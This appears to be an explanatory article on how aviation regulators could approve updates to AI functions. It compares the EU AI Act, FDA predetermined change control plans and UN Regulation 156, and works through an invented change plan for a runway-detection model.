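The EU AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI, but it applies to aircraft design only through aviation law. Under Article 108 of the Act, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, the European Commission must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act when it writes aviation rules on AI used as a safety component. These requirements cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to that section.

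A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept this arrangement. It entered into force on 27 July, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. A legal commentary, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, describes the aviation change as a technical correction. The Omnibus goes further for machinery, requiring the Commission to add the Section 2 requirements to the machinery rules, along with the Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Aviation already has its own rules on most of these subjects.

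Under the AI Act, a provider of high-risk AI must normally have a system assessed again after a "substantial modification". Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

Aircraft manufacturers cannot rely on this exception, because Article 43 is outside Section 2. Section 2 requires technical documentation, which must describe any pre-determined changes. Aviation rules that followed Section 2 closely could therefore require manufacturers to describe their planned changes without permitting them. The exception is also written for systems that continue to learn, which EASA would not yet allow in safety-related uses.

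### How change plans work for medical software

In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI, issued in December 2024, divides each plan into three parts. The example in the table is invented.

| Part | What it contains | Example: software that flags possible strokes on brain scans |
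|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the company intends to make | Retrain the model to work with two more makes of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How the company will manage data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks | Test on 500 unseen scans from each make and find at least 95% of strokes |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together | More hospitals can use it, but accuracy on older scanners might fall |

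Under the plan, the company can release the retrained model without a new application to the FDA only if the model passes. A change that gives the software a new purpose, such as finding tumours, is outside the plan and would normally need a new application.

Two details of the law would be useful in aviation. The FDA may approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company cannot sell an inadequate product on the promise of later updates. When a company seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one, it must use the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under a plan. Small changes therefore cannot gradually lower the standard for later products.

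The comparison with medicine has limits. A doctor who doubts the software can often look at the scan again or order another test, while a pilot near the ground may have only seconds to notice a wrong outline. An aircraft update also has to work with other approved software, so a plan would have to specify which combinations it covers.

### How regulators approve carmakers' update processes

UN Regulation 156 takes a different approach to cars. An approval authority audits the carmaker's software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates. If the system passes, the carmaker receives a certificate valid for up to three years. The regulation applies in the EU and in other countries that have adopted it, but not in the United States.

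For each update, the carmaker must identify which vehicles it suits and determine whether it affects any system covered by the car's type approval. For example, the carmaker can release a correction to the map display under its approved process, but it must take a change to approved braking performance back to the authority. Software identification numbers help inspectors check that a car's software matches its approval. If an installation fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

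UN Regulation 156 therefore gives carmakers less freedom to change safety-critical software than their frequent wireless updates may suggest. It resembles EASA's approval of design organisations, because both let an authority assess how a company works. Unlike an FDA plan, it does not let carmakers agree in advance with the authority on the criteria that changes to an approved system must meet.

| Scheme | What receives approval or assessment in advance | What still needs a new approval or assessment |
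|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Specific changes and their tests | Significant changes outside the plan |
| EU AI Act | Changes described at the first assessment | Substantial modifications |
| UN Regulation 156 | The carmaker's update process | Updates that affect approved systems |
| Aircraft navigation databases | The supplier's process for preparing data | A change to the software that reads the data |

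Approving the process is enough for navigation databases because the data can be checked against an official publication. A runway detector's parameters can't be checked that way, so a change plan for an AI function would need acceptance criteria like the FDA's as well as control of the process.

### A plan for the runway detector

The following outline starts from version 8 of the Level C runway detector in the earlier example. All the limits are invented.

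| Part of the plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Correct labels or add pictures from within the operational design domain, then retrain a network of the same structure |
| Excluded changes | A new camera, a wider design domain, a new output or any use in steering |
| Data | Keep numbered datasets, check labels independently and reserve some airports for testing |
| Average performance | Outline the runway in time on at least 97% of approaches, overall and at each airport |
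| New errors | In 2,000 older approaches, allow at most 4 new misses compared with the version in service and 10 compared with version 8 |
| Attempts | Try at most three candidates on the reserved test data for each release |
| Tests on the aircraft's computer | Repeat the accuracy tests and confirm timing and memory |
| Silent run | Compare the old and new models for three months |
| Impact assessment | Review effects on pilots, other software and the safety assessment |
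| Release | Have an authorised person approve the version, give it a part number and tell pilots where it performs worse |
| Withdrawal | Keep the previous version approved, and set a miss rate at which airlines must return to it |
| Expiry | Have the authority review the plan after two years or six releases, whichever comes first |

The first attempt at version 8 had six new misses and would have exceeded the limit on new errors. The second had two and would have passed.

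The requirement for each airport is harder to test. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 3% of runways at one airport, engineers need at least 99 approaches there without a miss. At an airport with two flights a week, collecting them would take almost a year. The plan would have to let engineers group similar small airports or use recorded flights from other airlines. Otherwise, it would have to exclude such airports from claims about the new version.

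The limit on attempts reduces the chance that an inadequate model passes by luck. Suppose a model that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing the test. If engineers try 20 such models and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. With three models, it is 14%. Engineers also have to replace the reserved data from time to time, because they learn something about it from every result and may begin to design models that suit it.

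If an AI tool labels the new pictures and nobody independently verifies the labels, the manufacturer should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk, according to EASA's advice to Asian and Pacific authorities.

### Which updates would qualify

A few possible updates show how narrow this plan is.

| Update | Allowed by the plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add pictures of another pale runway | Yes | The design domain already includes low contrast |
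| Correct wrong labels and retrain | Yes | The function and its conditions stay the same |
| Use a larger network | No | The timing and memory evidence no longer applies |
| Outline taxiways as well | No | The detector gains a new function |
| Use the outline to steer the aircraft | No | An error could do much more harm |

Version 8 would not have qualified under a similar plan approved with version 7, because its engineers had to add contrast to the design domain. The most important update in the example would have needed ordinary approval, and the plan would have sped up only later updates for similar runways.

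A manufacturer could try to avoid this with a broader plan, such as one permitting "any retraining that improves safety". The authority would then have little idea what it was approving, and the engineers could not set meaningful pass marks because they would not know which conditions to test. It is better to start with a narrow plan and ask the authority to extend it after each new kind of change has gone through ordinary approval once.

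A plan also suits some AI functions better than others. If software locates runways, engineers can count its misses because each runway has a surveyed position. Kairós Aeroespacial is developing a cockpit program that helps crews compare options and see where information is uncertain. Engineers would find it much harder to agree on a pass mark for whether a new version of that program presents a pilot's options fairly.

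### Small changes that add up

Ten updates that each pass their tests could produce a model that the authority would not have approved in one step. If the plan compared each version only with its predecessor, each update could add four new misses. After ten releases, the detector might miss 40 approaches that version 8 had handled correctly, out of the 2,000 older ones. It would still achieve 97% overall if the updates had corrected at least five of version 8's 25 misses.

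The second limit, ten new misses compared with version 8, prevents this. A manufacturer that reaches it has to submit its next version for ordinary approval, and that version becomes the new baseline. The limit will sometimes block a worthwhile update, such as one that corrects 20 misses but brings the new ones to 11. The authority can then look at the 11 misses and decide whether the improvement justifies them.

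If the detector improves with every release, pilots may gradually come to trust it more and look outside less carefully, which no test on pictures will show. The original safety assessment may have assumed that pilots would notice a missing outline within a few seconds. Before renewing the plan, the authority could ask for a simulator trial in which crews use the latest version and the outline fails without warning.

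Changes elsewhere on the aircraft can also accumulate. A new display might show the outline more faintly, or a new procedure might give pilots more to do during the approach. The impact assessment for each release therefore has to cover the aircraft's current configuration, even if the authority approved the plan for an earlier one.

### Who would approve each release

European manufacturers with a design organisation approval could use it to classify each update and approve the minor ones themselves. They could argue that retraining a network without changing its structure is not the kind of deep change that EASA's guidance treats as major for Level C code. But EASA did not write this guidance for trained models, and retraining can change nearly all the parameters. An update could also be major if it changed what pilots had to watch for, because that could have an appreciable effect on operation.

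Even then, the company might not have to wait for EASA, since some design organisations are allowed to approve certain major changes themselves. EASA could add updates made under the plan to the company's terms of approval, perhaps after approving the first two or three releases itself. In the US, the FAA could let members of a manufacturer's ODA unit check releases on its behalf.

Today, a manufacturer and its authority may have to discuss which tests a model needs each time it is retrained. Under either system, they would agree on the tests once, in a plan, and the signatory's task would become checking that each release followed the plan and passed the tests. The company would still need complete evidence for each version. This would be a form of continuous delivery, because a person would still decide whether to release each version.

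### The case for plans, and the objections

For manufacturers, the main attraction is a more predictable release date at a lower cost. Suppose a plan takes 6,000 hours to prepare and reduces the fixed work on each release from 2,000 hours to 500. It would take four releases to save the hours spent preparing the plan, or six if a quarter of the updates turned out to need ordinary approval. A manufacturer that updates its model once every two years would gain little, especially if the plan expired before it had saved that many hours.

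Change plans approved in advance could also improve safety. Engineers who set pass marks before they see any results cannot relax those marks later to meet a delivery date. The authority can spend more time on the tests and less on reading similar documents for every release. Engineers could correct known problems sooner, and airlines would know in advance which older version they could return to.

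However, a change plan gives the manufacturer more responsibility for judging its own work. Boeing judged the 737 MAX navigation fault acceptable long before it told most operators about it, and a manufacturer with a change plan might similarly classify an awkward result as harmless. The authority should therefore receive the results of both failed and successful candidates, have access to the data, and be able to suspend the plan without first proving that an aircraft is unsafe.

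That requires authorities to employ people who can assess datasets and statistical tests. EASA suggests that Asian and Pacific authorities ask what expertise, test evidence and audit access they need, and what they should leave to independent assessors. An authority without such staff would do better to review each release separately until it has them, because a mistake in a plan could affect every version released under it.

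The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wants AI to meet the same standards as other aircraft systems. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing people cannot understand or trace, are unsuitable for safety-critical use. A change plan would make the reasons for an update and its test results easier to trace, but the model's parameters would remain just as hard to understand. If authorities accepted the ECA's position in full, better update procedures would not be enough to get many neural networks approved.

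The ECA also wants periodic reassessments, which a plan with an expiry date would provide, and strict limits on the use of pilots' data. It says manufacturers should use this data only with pilots' collective consent and within the scope of the system as originally certified, and that an agreement should compensate pilots if the data has commercial value. A plan that names its data sources and purposes would give pilots something specific to agree to. It would also need to explain what happens if they withdraw consent, since the manufacturer might then be unable to collect the approach data it needs to test the next version.
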